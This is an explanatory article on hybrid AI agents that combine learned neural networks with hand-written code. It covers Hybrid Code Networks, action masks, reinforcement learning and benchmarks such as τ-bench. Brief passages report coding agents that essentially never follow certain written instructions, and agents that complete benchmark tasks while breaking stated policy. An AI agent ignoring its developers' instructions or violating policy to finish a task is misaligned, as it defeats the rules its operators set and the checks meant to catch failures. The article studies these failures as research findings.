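# Combining learned neural networks with hand-written code in AI agents

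## Learned and programmed parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. In some agents a trained neural network makes every choice, while others leave part of the work to ordinary code written by programmers. *Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) illustrates the reason for this division with a banking assistant that must not retrieve account information until the user has logged in. A programmer can enforce that rule in every conversation with a single line of code that blocks the account action until the user logs in. Without that line, a network would have to learn the rule from example conversations, and nobody could be sure that it would follow the rule in a conversation unlike the examples.

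Williams and colleagues point out that a network may need thousands of training dialogs to learn to sort a list of database results, a task that takes only a few lines of code. Their solution was a hybrid system, an agent in which a trained network and explicit program code each make some of the decisions. In a rule-based system, all decisions come from code.

### Policies, hidden states and pipelines

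An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a function that gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. The agent can take the most probable action or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A programmer can write a policy by hand, for instance as a flow chart. A neural network can also learn one from examples of correct behavior or by trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

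In a conversation, the current situation includes what people said earlier. A user's "yes" means nothing without the question before it. A recurrent neural network deals with this by reading a sequence step by step and carrying a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the past. At step t it combines the new input x with the previous hidden state h:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

The network then computes a probability for each action from h(t). Training sets the parameters of f, and no one specifies what the hidden state should contain. It ends up holding whatever helped to predict the right action. This saves a lot of design work, but a developer cannot look up in the hidden state whether the user has logged in.

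Older dialog systems ran as a pipeline of separate modules, with no such opaque summary. The survey *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (2023) lists the usual four. If a user types "somewhere cheap in Paris", the language understanding module extracts the intent (find a restaurant) and the details (price: cheap, city: Paris). The state tracking module merges these with what the user said before. The policy module picks the next step, perhaps asking how many people will come, and the generation module puts the question into words.

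A designer has to decide in advance what the tracked state contains. Williams and colleagues note that it is often unclear how much history to keep. The policy's only input is this state, so it cannot use any detail the designer left out. Each module also needs its own specially labeled training data. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes that labeling as costly and adds that moving to a new subject area requires redesigning the states and actions by hand.

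End-to-end learning removes those boundaries by training one network to go from raw input to action, with no hand-written steps in between. Glasmachers (2017) explains in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that gradient-based learning adjusts the system as a whole, so every module must be differentiable. This means the training procedure must be able to calculate how a small change to any internal number would change the final error. An ordinary if-statement or database lookup breaks that calculation. End-to-end learning is attractive for dialog because transcripts are enough for training, with no labels for the state. Williams and colleagues describe their system as end-to-end for this reason, but it is a hybrid under the stricter definition because code takes part in its decisions.

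Language models have since taken over most of the roles that recurrent networks had in 2017. Nearly all of them use the transformer, an architecture that processes a whole sequence in parallel. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) attributes the change partly to the transformer's more efficient training. Recurrence has partly returned. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Li and colleagues trained a language model with three recurrent layers for every transformer-style attention layer. It matched a closely comparable transformer on a standard knowledge test after training on 49% less text. ("Hybrid" refers to the two kinds of network layer, not to hand-written rules.) Merrill and colleagues also cite theoretical results that transformers cannot robustly represent some problems of state tracking, which means keeping a running record of what has changed.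 Keeping that record in ordinary code avoids this limit.

Newer language models can already hold a conversation, and *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) reports that customer service agents built on them handle a wide range of queries with minimal task-specific training data. Saving a few thousand training dialogs was a strong reason for writing code in 2017. It is now a weaker reason, at least for conversation, but the reason behind the login rule has not changed.

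### Three jobs for code

The hand-written code in a hybrid system typically grounds entities, tracks state and restricts actions. Entity grounding links a mention to a specific item, such as matching the words "Jennifer Jones" to a row in a database of contacts. State tracking keeps an explicit record of what the user and the agent have said, done or found so far. In the restaurant system of Williams and colleagues, when a user asked for "cheap" and later said "expensive", the software replaced price=cheap with price=expensive. To restrict actions, the code checks such a record and rules some options out, so that a phone assistant cannot place a call before it has found a number.

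These jobs remain in language model agents, where a language model uses tools over several steps. The surrounding software, or harness, feeds the model information and runs its actions. Designers choose how much the harness checks those actions, if at all. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, where code enforces some rules and leaves others to the agent. If an agent submits a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, code returns an error. The baggage allowance, however, appears only in a written policy. The agent has to read the policy, work out the allowance from the customer's membership and cabin class, and enter the number of paid bags, and nothing stops it from entering the wrong number.

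### How a mask changes the probabilities

The most exact way to restrict a policy is an action mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per action. Code sets m(a) to 1 if action a is allowed at this moment and to 0 if it is forbidden. If p(a) is the network's probability for action a, the masked probability is

p′(a) = m(a)p(a) / Σ_b m(b)p(b)

The top of the fraction wipes out forbidden actions. The bottom adds up the probability left on the allowed ones, so that dividing by it makes the results sum to 1 again. Take an invented banking assistant whose user has asked for a balance without logging in:

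| Action | p(a) | m(a) | m(a)p(a) | p′(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the balance | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the user to log in | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Ask which account | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| End the conversation | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The code has set the probability of the forbidden action to exactly zero, even though the network favored it. The network still determines the choice among the allowed actions. Their relative probabilities are unchanged, so asking for a login is still 2.5 times as likely as asking which account.

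*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the denominator the feasible mass. If the network had given showing the balance a probability of 0.98, the feasible mass would have been 0.02, and the mask would have multiplied the remaining probabilities by 50. The assistant's action would then have depended on probabilities that were originally very small and that training may never have shaped carefully.

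The same formula works on language models, where the actions are tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that if code masks every token that could not lead to a valid output, any finished output obeys the chosen grammar. They also show that masking step by step is different from selecting the model's most likely valid output. In their example, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time, but then almost always continues with another "b", which is invalid. As a result, only about 6% of the unmasked model's valid outputs start with "b". The masked model still starts with "b" 40% of the time, because "b" is allowed as a first token, and the mask then forces an ending to which the model had given a probability of 1%.

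Researchers disagree about how much this hurts in practice. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that masking the final answer generally improves it when the model's preceding reasoning stays fixed. Part of this follows from arithmetic. If the correct answer is valid, each masked step divides its probability by a number no greater than one, so masking can't lower its probability. But wrong answers in a valid format can also become more likely, and some may gain more than the correct answer.

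### What each side expects

Advocates of hybrids expect them to need less training data and to follow certain rules without exception. The second expectation has become the main one for language model agents. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model follows a rule in a prompt only with some probability, and that small error rates compound. If a model takes the right step 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step procedure without error in about 61% of runs. The programming language guarantees that a loop in code runs all 50 times. The calculation somewhat overstates the problem, since a capable agent can notice and repair a mistake. Qi, Zhang and colleagues also accept that exploratory work with no known structure may be better left to the model.

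Coding agents can fail in a less random way. Developers give these agents files of written instructions, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that disobedience was concentrated in particular instructions that the agents essentially never followed. A developer who checks only a few rules may find that the agent follows all of them and miss the ones it ignores. The paper recommends pairing written instructions with automated checks wherever agents prove unreliable.

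People who favor end-to-end systems point to the weaknesses of hand-written rules. Someone has to foresee each situation a rule covers, and users do things nobody foresaw. For example, a program that looks for the word "cheap" will miss "nothing too fancy". A network trained on varied examples has a fair chance of handling a phrase it has never seen, and it should improve as data and computing power grow, whereas a rule improves only when somebody rewrites it. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known statement of this view. Some researchers doubted the view from early on. Glasmachers reported simple experiments in which training several modules jointly was inefficient and, at worst, failed completely. The success of large language models has eased much of that doubt for language tasks.

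### Measures of comparison

One can compare such different designs by the data they need, their task success, their consistency over repeated runs and their rule violations.

Data needed means the number of labeled conversations, games or hours of driving required to reach a given level of performance. A fair comparison also counts the labor of writing code by hand. Task success is the share of tasks an agent completes. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues measure it by checking whether the database at the end of a conversation matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

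"τ-bench" introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight trials, the estimate for two attempts is 15/28, or about 54%. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is about 96%, so this more lenient measure can make an agent look much more reliable. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the benchmark's shop tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others much less reliably.

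Dhage (2026) points out in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* that consistency does not prove quality, since a run can be "deterministic and wrong". The study also shows that consistency scores can reflect differences in wording rather than in actions. Dhage tested two small language models on a loan calculation and a contract-sorting task, with code that fixed the order of steps and the tool for each. In one of the four pairings of model and task, the share of runs that exactly matched the most common run fell from 56% to 38%, although the models' actions hardly varied. The variation was in the wording of the plan each model wrote beforehand. Once the code required plans in a fixed format, the share reached 100% in three pairings and 98% in the fourth. Some of that gain is built in, because the software then logged a standardized plan instead of the model's own words.

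Rule violations should be counted separately from task success, because an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule. In τ-bench, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still earn full marks. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) measures "completion under policy", which credits a task only if the agent finished it with no violations. The severity of violations also matters, since a wrongful transfer can do more harm than many clumsy replies.

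AI agents can improve on one measure without improving on another. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. The newest models broke far fewer rules, as judged by a language model, but were only slightly more consistent.

### What a guarantee depends on

A mask guarantees that the agent will not take an action the code has marked as forbidden, but the code may have marked the wrong actions. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, noting that a grammar mask controls what the model can emit but does not ensure that the resulting program is correct.

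The rule itself may be wrong. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) notes that a mask can encode a rule of thumb as easily as a strict impossibility. Rules of thumb have exceptions, and when one comes up, the mask gives the best action a probability of zero, however strongly the network favors it.

A sound rule can also lead to the wrong action when it relies on false information about the situation. *FraudBench* (2026) tests agents against fraudsters in a simulated bank, where the identity check requires a match on two of four personal details. A thief who has phished two of them passes, so code that blocks account access until the check succeeds would work as its programmer intended and still give the thief access.

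## How a Hybrid Code Network runs a conversation

At each step of a conversation, the recurrent network in a Hybrid Code Network picks an action from a list the developer has prepared, rather than composing a sentence. Most are action templates, which are sentences with blanks that code fills in, such as "[city], right?" The rest are API actions, which run a function in the developer's software, for example to place a phone call. Williams and colleagues needed 16 templates for a simulated restaurant-booking task, and 58 for a restaurant task drawn from real conversations between people and computers.

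### From the user's words to the next action

Each cycle starts with text from the user, which the software turns into numbers in two ways. The first is a bag of words, a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, showing whether that word occurs in the text. The second is a sentence embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Williams and colleagues computed it by averaging ready-made embeddings of the words. Both methods lose word order, but the embedding helps the network treat "inexpensive" much like "cheap", even if only one occurs in the training dialogs.

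An entity extraction module then marks the names, places and other items in the text. For the restaurant tasks, the module simply searched for known names. The developer's tracking code then matches these items to what they refer to and updates its record of the conversation.

The tracking code can also return an action mask, which rules out certain actions, and a set of context features, which are numbers that the developer expects to help the network choose an action. The second restaurant task had 14 context features, all yes-or-no facts, such as whether the system had already searched the database and whether the search had found anything. The network has to learn from examples how these facts should affect its choice.

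The software joins these numbers, the mask and the system's previous action into one list. The recurrent network combines the list with its hidden state and calculates a probability for every action. Williams and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose internal gates help it retain information over many steps. Code then applies the mask and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the paper's illustration, a user asks a weather bot about the coming week in Seattle. After masking, the forecast function has a probability of 0.93, "Anything else?" has 0.07 and "[city], right?" has zero.

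In normal use, the system takes the most probable action. During reinforcement learning, it picks an action at random, weighted by the probabilities, so it sometimes tries alternatives. Code fills any blanks from its record, turning "[city], right?" into "Seattle, right?", and shows the sentence to the user. If the action is an API action, code runs the function instead, and the results can become features in the next step. Williams and Liden (2017), in *Demonstration of interactive teaching for end-to-end dialog control with hybrid code networks*, explain that the software then calls the network again without waiting for the user. A single request can therefore set off several actions in a row.

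### A worked example: two people called Joe

Williams and colleagues also built a phone dialer on Microsoft's staff directory. *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (Williams and Zweig, 2016) describes an earlier version in more detail. The dialer has 14 actions, two of which are API actions. One places a call, and the other selects a contact's phone type when the directory lists only one. The published example dialogs show ten of the 14 actions, enough to follow a short conversation.

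Suppose the directory contains two Joes. Joe Adamson has only a work phone, while Joe Baker has a work phone and a mobile. This directory, the exact masks and all the probabilities below are illustrative, but the masks follow the published rules. Code allows an action if it can fill all the action's blanks, and it blocks impossible actions, such as dialing before it has found a number.

At the start the record is empty, so the mask blocks the eight actions that have blanks to fill. That leaves the greeting, "How can I help you?", and an apologetic goodbye, and the network picks the greeting. The user says "Call Joe", then answers the system's next two questions with "Joe Baker" and "his cell".

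| Latest event | What the code stores | What the code masks | What the network decides (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for Joe | Name: Joe. Two people match. No phone type. | Asking which phone, two apologies for a missing number, selecting the only phone type, announcing the call, placing the call | Ask for the full name 0.75, name not found 0.15, greeting 0.05, goodbye 0.05 |
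| The user names Joe Baker | Name: Joe Baker. One match, with a mobile and a work phone. No phone type. | The two apologies, selecting the only phone type, announcing the call, placing the call | Ask which phone 0.90, four other actions 0.10 |
| The user says "his cell" | As before, plus phone type: mobile, and the number | Selecting the only phone type | Announce the call 0.85, place the call 0.10, seven other actions 0.05 |
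| The system has announced the call | No change | No change | Place the call 0.95, eight other actions 0.05 |

The mask leaves the first of these decisions to the network. It allows the sentence "Sorry, I don't know of any names called Joe", even though it would be false, because the code can fill its single blank. One context feature is the number of people who match the name, and the network has to learn from examples to ask for the full name when this number is above one. The developer could instead have written a stricter mask and left the network less to learn.

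By the third decision, the mask blocks almost nothing and would let the system dial without announcing the call. The published examples all announce the call first, so the network learns to do the same, but nothing guarantees this. Jason Williams had written a guarantee of this kind into an earlier AT&T voice dialer that covered 50,000 employees. *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (Williams, 2008) describes how hand-written code listed the allowed actions at every step and a learned component chose among them. The code allowed the system to transfer a call only after it had tried to confirm the name.

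The code's record stays the same between the third and fourth decisions. The correct action changes only because the system has now announced the call. The network can distinguish the two situations because it receives the previous action as an input.

If the user had chosen Joe Adamson, for whom the directory lists only one phone type, the mask would have allowed the API action that selects it. The network would have picked that action, the code would have stored "work" as the phone type, and the software would have run the network again to announce the phone call. One of the paper's example dialogs ends this way.

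### Two kinds of memory

The code stores exact values, such as the name Joe Baker and the phone type "mobile". The hidden state carries other history that helps choose the next action, such as which questions the system has already asked. Williams and colleagues trained the 2017 version of the dialer with a simulated user, so they left out the word counts and the sentence embedding. Apart from the mask and the previous action, the network received only 17 context features. The network never processed names, so what it learned about one contact applied equally to a contact added later.

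Williams and Zweig tested whether the hidden state was necessary by replacing the LSTM with a network of the same size that had no memory. They trained both networks on the dialer's 21 example dialogs. Either network could learn to reproduce ten of the dialogs, but only the LSTM could reproduce all 21. Some turns had identical current inputs but different correct actions, depending on what had happened earlier in the conversation. Williams and Zweig note that a developer could write extra features to describe that history, but they preferred to let the network learn what to keep.

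DeepPavlov, an open-source dialog library from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, includes an independent version of the design. Its documentation page *Goal-Oriented Dialogue Bot* includes a logged conversation that shows both kinds of memory in use. The user asked for cheap food, then French food, then something expensive. The code searched for cheap restaurants, then cheap French ones, then expensive French ones, because each new value replaced only an older value of the same kind.

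The network chose actions less reliably in that conversation. The bot recommended a restaurant called Cote, and the user asked which part of town it was in. The network chose to search again, and the bot gave the location of a different restaurant. When a search finds several restaurants, the library's source code drops the one already offered, which would explain the switch. Later the user said "ok, thank you!" and the bot replied by describing the restaurant again.

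Tracking code can cause errors too. The 2016 dialer kept every value until the user supplied a new one. If someone asked for Joe Baker's mobile and then switched to Joe Adamson, the code would still hold "mobile", which Adamson does not have. The system might then output an apology for lacking a number the user had not requested. The network could learn to work around the outdated value with more training, but removing the value would require changing the code.

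### What the developer writes

The developer's code for the 2016 dialer was 209 lines of Python. It tracked entities, calculated the mask and the context features, filled in blanks and ran the two API functions. The developer also had to write the templates and example dialogs and provide an entity extraction module.

One general rule can produce most of a mask. The function in DeepPavlov blocks any template with a blank that has no value in either the tracked record or the latest database result. It also forbids two database searches in a row. A developer who adds a template gets its basic mask without writing anything more.

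The hand-written code greatly reduces what the network has to learn. A network that generates replies word by word has to learn to form sentences and to carry a name from the user's request into its reply. The dialer's network only has to choose among 14 actions. With 32 numbers in its hidden state, it has roughly 10,000 adjustable parameters. However, the system can say only what its templates contain. In an example from Williams and Liden, a user asked a weather bot to search for sushi restaurants, and the bot gave a weather forecast because it had no suitable reply.

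Companies that already have a rule-based system can reuse it. *Conversation Learner* (Shukla, Liden and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft tool that converts a hand-written flow chart into a Hybrid Code Network. The tool follows every path through the chart to generate training dialogs and turns the rules for moving between steps into action masks. The new system starts out imitating the old one and can then learn from its mistakes.

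### Learning from example dialogs

The first way to train the network is imitation. A person supplies dialogs in which every system action is correct, and the network learns to assign those actions a high probability. The measure of error is cross-entropy. If a\*(t) is the correct action at step t and p′ is the probability after masking, the error for one dialog is

L = −Σ_t log p′(a\*(t))

The logarithm makes confident mistakes add a lot to the error. A correct action with a probability of 0.75 adds about 0.29, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3.0. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total error.

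Williams and colleagues updated the network's parameters after each training dialog, backpropagating the error through every step of the dialog. A mistake at the last step can therefore change what the network learns to store in its hidden state at the first step. They trained the dialer's network until it reproduced every training example.

The dialer's 21 examples averaged seven turns. They covered cases such as a name with several matches, a contact with one phone, and a request for a phone type that the directory did not list. Williams and Zweig could retrain the 2016 network on these examples in less than a second on an ordinary PC.

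### Learning from success and failure

Once the system talks to users, it can also learn by reinforcement, using only a signal of whether each conversation succeeded. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated user that picked a name and a phone type at random, sometimes ignored questions and sometimes gave up. In the 2016 version, the simulated user took 314 lines of code, more than the dialer itself.

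A failed dialog earns a return of 0. A success in T system turns earns

G = 0.95^(T−1)

so a success in four turns is worth about 0.86 and one in eight turns about 0.70. The discount favors short conversations.

After each dialog, a policy gradient method changes the network's parameters w:

w ← w + α (G − b) Σ_t ∇_w log π(a(t) | h(t); w)

Here π is the policy, a(t) is the action the system took, h(t) is the dialog history up to that point, and α sets the step size. The gradient ∇_w log π is the direction of change in w that would make the action more probable. The baseline b estimates the policy's average return from the last 100 dialogs. If b is 0.60, a success in four turns gives G − b = 0.26, and the update makes every action in that dialog somewhat more likely. A failed dialog gives −0.60, and the update makes all its actions less likely.

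A single update after a failed dialog also discourages the good actions in it. Ronald Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such updates still increase the expected reward on average, including in some tasks where the only reward comes at the end. Learning this way from scratch is slow because an untrained network rarely completes a conversation successfully by chance. Training the network to imitate a few dialogs first speeds up learning considerably.

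Reinforcement learning can also undo what the network learned by imitation. If every action counts as a turn, the conversation about Joe Baker takes five turns and earns a reward of about 0.81. Without the announcement before dialing, it would take four turns and earn about 0.86. The reward so defined favors dropping the announcement, although every published example includes it.

To prevent this, Williams and colleagues check after each reinforcement step whether the network still reproduces all the training dialogs. If it does not, they train it on those dialogs again until it does. Reinforcement can then change the policy's choices only for histories that don't appear in the training dialogs. In those cases the system might still skip the announcement, and only a mask could rule that out in every conversation.

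### Correcting an error by adding a dialog

The check lets developers fix a mistake simply by adding a corrected dialog to the set that the network must reproduce. Later reinforcement learning then cannot permanently undo the correction. Williams and colleagues showed that they could add dialogs one at a time while reinforcement learning was running. Developers could instead change the reward, but Williams and Zweig warn that this can alter the policy in ways that are hard to foresee.

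Williams and Liden built a web interface for correcting the network's mistakes. The developer opens a logged conversation, finds the first wrong action and selects the right one from a menu, or types a new template. For a request about sushi, for example, the developer typed "Sorry, I can't help with that". The software discards the rest of the conversation, because nobody knows how the user would have replied to the corrected action. It then adds the shortened dialog to the training set, retrains the network and deploys the new version.

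Developers can also teach the system while acting as a user. In one example, the developer typed "medium pizza with olives", and the extraction module missed the olives. The developer labeled them as a topping, and the software used the corrected label from then on. The interface then listed the possible actions, all but one of which the mask had ruled out.

Developers can find the network's mistakes faster by first reviewing the actions to which it assigned the lowest probabilities. When Williams and Zweig tested the dialer on dialogs outside its training set, about 15% of its actions were wrong, compared with 80% of the 20 actions with the lowest probabilities.

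Some errors need a change in the code instead. If the mask blocks the correct action, training cannot make the network reproduce the new dialog. DeepPavlov logs a warning when an example contains an action that its mask forbids. Likewise, if two examples have identical inputs but different correct actions, training cannot make the network reproduce both.

Conversation Learner lets people make these corrections without programming. They can correct an entity, choose a different action or write a new template. Shukla and colleagues tested it on 3,000 conversations from Microsoft's customer support, using a network converted from the existing rule-based system. Human judges initially preferred the network's version in 4.53% of conversations and the rule-based system's in 3.83%, and had no preference in the rest. After the team added three to five teaching dialogs, those shares changed to 13.8%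 and 0.81%. The team chose dialogs that showed common problems, such as users changing the subject or repeating themselves, so correcting a rare problem would probably have helped much less.

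## What Hybrid Code Networks gained and where they failed

Williams and colleagues tested the Hybrid Code Network on restaurant booking, customer support and the phone dialer. The restaurant conversations came from the bAbI dialog tasks, a public benchmark that Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) introduced in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*. Bordes and colleagues chose restaurant booking because hand-written systems already did it well, which made it a good test for finding weaknesses in learned ones.

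### Restaurant bookings, simulated and real

In Task 5 of the benchmark, a simulator produces complete restaurant booking conversations. The user asks for a table, changes the request, turns down restaurants until one appeals, and asks for its phone number or address. The simulator has 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the system, and it generated 1,000 training dialogs. The harder version of the test uses cuisines, cities and restaurants that never occur in those dialogs, so a network cannot rely on names it learned in training.

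Task 6 comes from real conversations collected for a 2014 competition in state tracking. Crowd workers talked to several versions of a spoken restaurant guide. The guide made speech recognition errors and other mistakes, and its questions did not always come in the same order. Bordes and colleagues converted these conversations into 1,618 dialogs for training, 500 for tuning and 1,117 for testing.

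Both tasks measure how well a system imitates recorded conversations. At each turn, the system receives the recorded conversation so far and has to produce the next reply. Williams and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it matched the recorded one exactly. Turn accuracy is the percentage of replies that are correct, and dialog accuracy is the percentage of conversations in which every reply is correct. The table shows both, using the harder version of Task 5.

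| System | Task 5, turns | Task 5, dialogs | Task 6, turns | Task 6, dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Memory network | 77.7 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| Query reduction network | 96.0 | not given | 51.1 | not given |
| Hybrid, no embedding or mask | 100 | 100 | 54.0 | 1.2 |
| Hybrid with embedding | 100 | 100 | 55.6 | 1.3 |
| Hybrid with mask | 100 | 100 | 53.1 | 1.9 |
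| Hybrid with both | 100 | 100 | 52.7 | 1.5 |

Bordes and colleagues tested a memory network, which stores the earlier sentences of a conversation and learns which to consult. The query reduction network, by Min Joon Seo and colleagues, was the best learned system before the hybrid.

Every version of the hybrid got Task 5 entirely right, but so did a program with no learned parts, because the simulator follows fixed rules that a programmer who knows them can reproduce in code. Task 5 therefore gives no reason to prefer a hybrid to plain rules, though it does show how much trouble a network can have with something a programmer finds trivial. One of the benchmark's smaller tasks only requires the system to offer restaurants in order of rating until the user accepts one. The memory network got 74.9% of the replies right on that task and completed at most 2% of the dialogs. In the hybrid, code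 sorted the search results, and the network only had to learn when to offer the next one.

All the systems did much worse on real conversations. Bordes and colleagues studied the training dialogs and wrote 28 rules, which reproduced a third of the recorded replies. The hybrid reproduced 52.7% to 55.6%, 1.6 to 4.5 percentage points more than the query reduction network.

Fewer than 2% of the dialogs, or roughly 13 to 21 of the 1,117, had every reply right. This is less bad than it sounds, because the recorded guide spoke eight times in an average dialog, and a system that gets each reply right 55.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get eight in a row right only 0.9% of the time. A sensible reply can also differ from the recorded one. The organizers of the 2014 competition deliberately gave the guide a different policy in the test conversations, so a system that copied the training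 conversations had learned a policy the test guide didn't follow. This may also be why the 28 rules did worse on the test dialogs than on the tuning dialogs, where they scored 40.7%. The experiment doesn't show how many of the hybrid's other replies would have satisfied a user.

Later changes to the network raised turn accuracy a little. *Alquist 2.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) replaced the word counts and averaged embeddings with a convolutional layer, which detects short patterns of neighboring words. On Task 6, this layer raised turn accuracy from 57.6% to 58.9% with one set of word embeddings but lowered it from 57.4% to 56.3% with another. The best version still got only 0.5% of dialogs right. *Hybrid Code Networks using a convolutional neural network as an input layer* (Marek, 2019) also reports that the layer improves turn accuracy.

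### Training data saved by code

The hybrid's main gain was that it needed less training data. On Task 6, it took about 200 dialogs to match earlier learned models trained on all 1,618. Williams and colleagues measured this by training on increasingly large samples and averaging the results over five runs, each with the dialogs in a different random order.

The Hybrid Code Network could learn from fewer dialogs because it also had about 250 lines of Python and 58 templates. The rival models had no such code. The templates alone made the task much smaller, since the Hybrid Code Network only had to choose among 58 templates, while the memory network had to pick each Task 6 reply from 2,406 complete sentences and API calls. The count of 200 dialogs leaves out the programmer's time, so it understates the work that went into the Hybrid Code Network.

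Some of the code also came from the training data. The recorded guide sometimes announced that no restaurant matched a request without first searching the database. To reproduce this, Williams and colleagues built a table from the training dialogs of searches that had found nothing, and two of the 14 context features used it. They do not mention rebuilding the table for the smaller samples. If it was built from all 1,618 dialogs in every run, the true reduction in training data was somewhat smaller than reported.

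### What the mask contributed

Williams and colleagues trained the hybrid with both the mask and the sentence embedding, with each alone, and with neither. On Task 5, both components substantially reduced the number of training dialogs the network needed, but all four versions eventually reached 100% accuracy.

On Task 6 the mask slightly lowered turn accuracy, by 0.9 points in the versions without the embedding and 2.9 points in those with it. Dialog accuracy rose, but only by about eight dialogs without the embedding and two with it, which is too few to mean much.

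The paper does not explain the drop in turn accuracy. A likely cause is that the mask's rules assumed a sensible restaurant guide, and the recorded guide was not always sensible. One rule forbade asking for information the system already had. But a guide that has misheard someone may well ask again, and a masked network cannot reproduce that question, however many examples it has seen. If so, the mask might have improved the conversation for a real user while lowering turn accuracy.

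The test is also limited because the mask is both an input to the network and a filter on its output. Removing the mask takes away information as well as the restriction, and either change could raise or lower accuracy.

### The contribution of templates and tracking

All four versions of the hybrid kept the templates and the tracking code, so the 2017 experiments don't measure how much these parts contributed. Two other sets of results give a rough idea.

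The first comes from the memory network. Bordes and colleagues tested it with and without a simple form of entity grounding. If a word in a candidate reply appeared in both the restaurant database and the earlier conversation, the software marked the candidate with the word's type, such as "cuisine" or "phone number". The network could then learn to give "the phone number from the search result" rather than a particular string, so it could handle restaurants it had never seen. In a small task that only involved giving phone numbers and addresses, this raised accuracy on unseen restaurants from 57.6% to 100%. On the harder version of Task 5, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 77.7%, the figure in the table above. The strongest memory network on Task 5 therefore had a little of the help that the hybrid gets from its code.

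When the network had seen the test restaurants in training, the markers lowered its Task 5 dialog accuracy from 49.4% to 19.7%, and they made no difference on Task 6.

The second set of results comes from the open-source version of the hybrid. DeepPavlov's *Dialogue Bot for goal-oriented task* reports that a basic bot reproduced 38.1% of replies, and a bot with an entity extraction module and word embeddings reproduced 53.2%. The basic bot's tracking code receives nothing from the user's words, so the network has no record of what the user wants, and the code can fill blanks only from database results. DeepPavlov's later documentation gives 54.2% for a bot with the extraction module, without mentioning embeddings.

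The gain of about 15 points is far larger than any effect of the mask in the 2017 table. Hand-written code does not account for all of it, because DeepPavlov's recommended extraction module is a trained network. The scores are also not directly comparable with those of Williams and colleagues, because DeepPavlov relabeled the actions and mixed the training and tuning conversations before dividing them again. This removed the mismatch between the guide's policies, but DeepPavlov's best bot still reached only about 55.5%.

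### A commercial rule-based system as the opponent

Researchers wrote the 28 rules in Task 6 as a baseline. Customer support professionals at Microsoft had built an elaborate rule-based system that served real customers by text, which offered a tougher comparison. Williams and colleagues obtained its logs for two common problems, a forgotten password and an inaccessible account.

The researchers read each logged conversation from the beginning and judged the rule-based system's actions in order. They kept an action if it was the best one, and when several seemed reasonable, they kept the system's choice. At the first wrong action, they substituted the right one and discarded the rest of the conversation. By this standard, the system had handled 64.9% of the 148 password test dialogs and 42.1% of the 60 account test dialogs without a mistake.

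Dialog accuracy would have been an unfair way to compare the two systems, because the labeled dialogs stop where the rules went wrong. If the rules failed on the third turn of a conversation that should have taken six, a network that got those three turns right would get credit for a complete success, even though it was never tested on the other three.

Williams and colleagues instead asked which system made the first mistake in each dialog. Their measure is

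ΔP = (W − L) / N

where W is the number of test dialogs in which the rules went wrong before the network, L is the number in which the network went wrong first, and N is the number of all test dialogs. If the network outlasted the rules in 30 dialogs out of 100, and the rules outlasted the network in 20, ΔP would be 0.10. Any value above zero favors the network. The network cannot win a dialog in which the rules made no mistake, so ΔP could not exceed about 0.35 for passwords and 0.58 for accounts.

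The network overtook the rules after training on about 30 dialogs, with no domain code. The team wrote no tracking code because names and other entities didn't affect the course of these conversations, and no mask because any question could follow any other. The network chose among seven prepared actions for passwords and 16 for accounts, and its hidden state was the only memory. The experiment is good evidence that a learned policy can beat carefully written rules. It is not evidence for combining a learned policy with hand-written code, although Williams and colleagues presented it as a success of the Hybrid Code Network.

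The comparison also favors the network, because it learned from dialogs in which people had corrected the rules' mistakes, while the rules stayed the same. A support professional given the same 30 corrected dialogs might have improved the flow chart too, but the experiment did not test this.

Williams and colleagues used the old rules to generate artificial training dialogs, 75 for passwords and 325 for accounts, in which the customer always gave an expected answer. Adding these to the real dialogs helped a little with passwords and a lot with accounts, probably because the account flow chart was large and the 56 real training dialogs left much of it uncovered.

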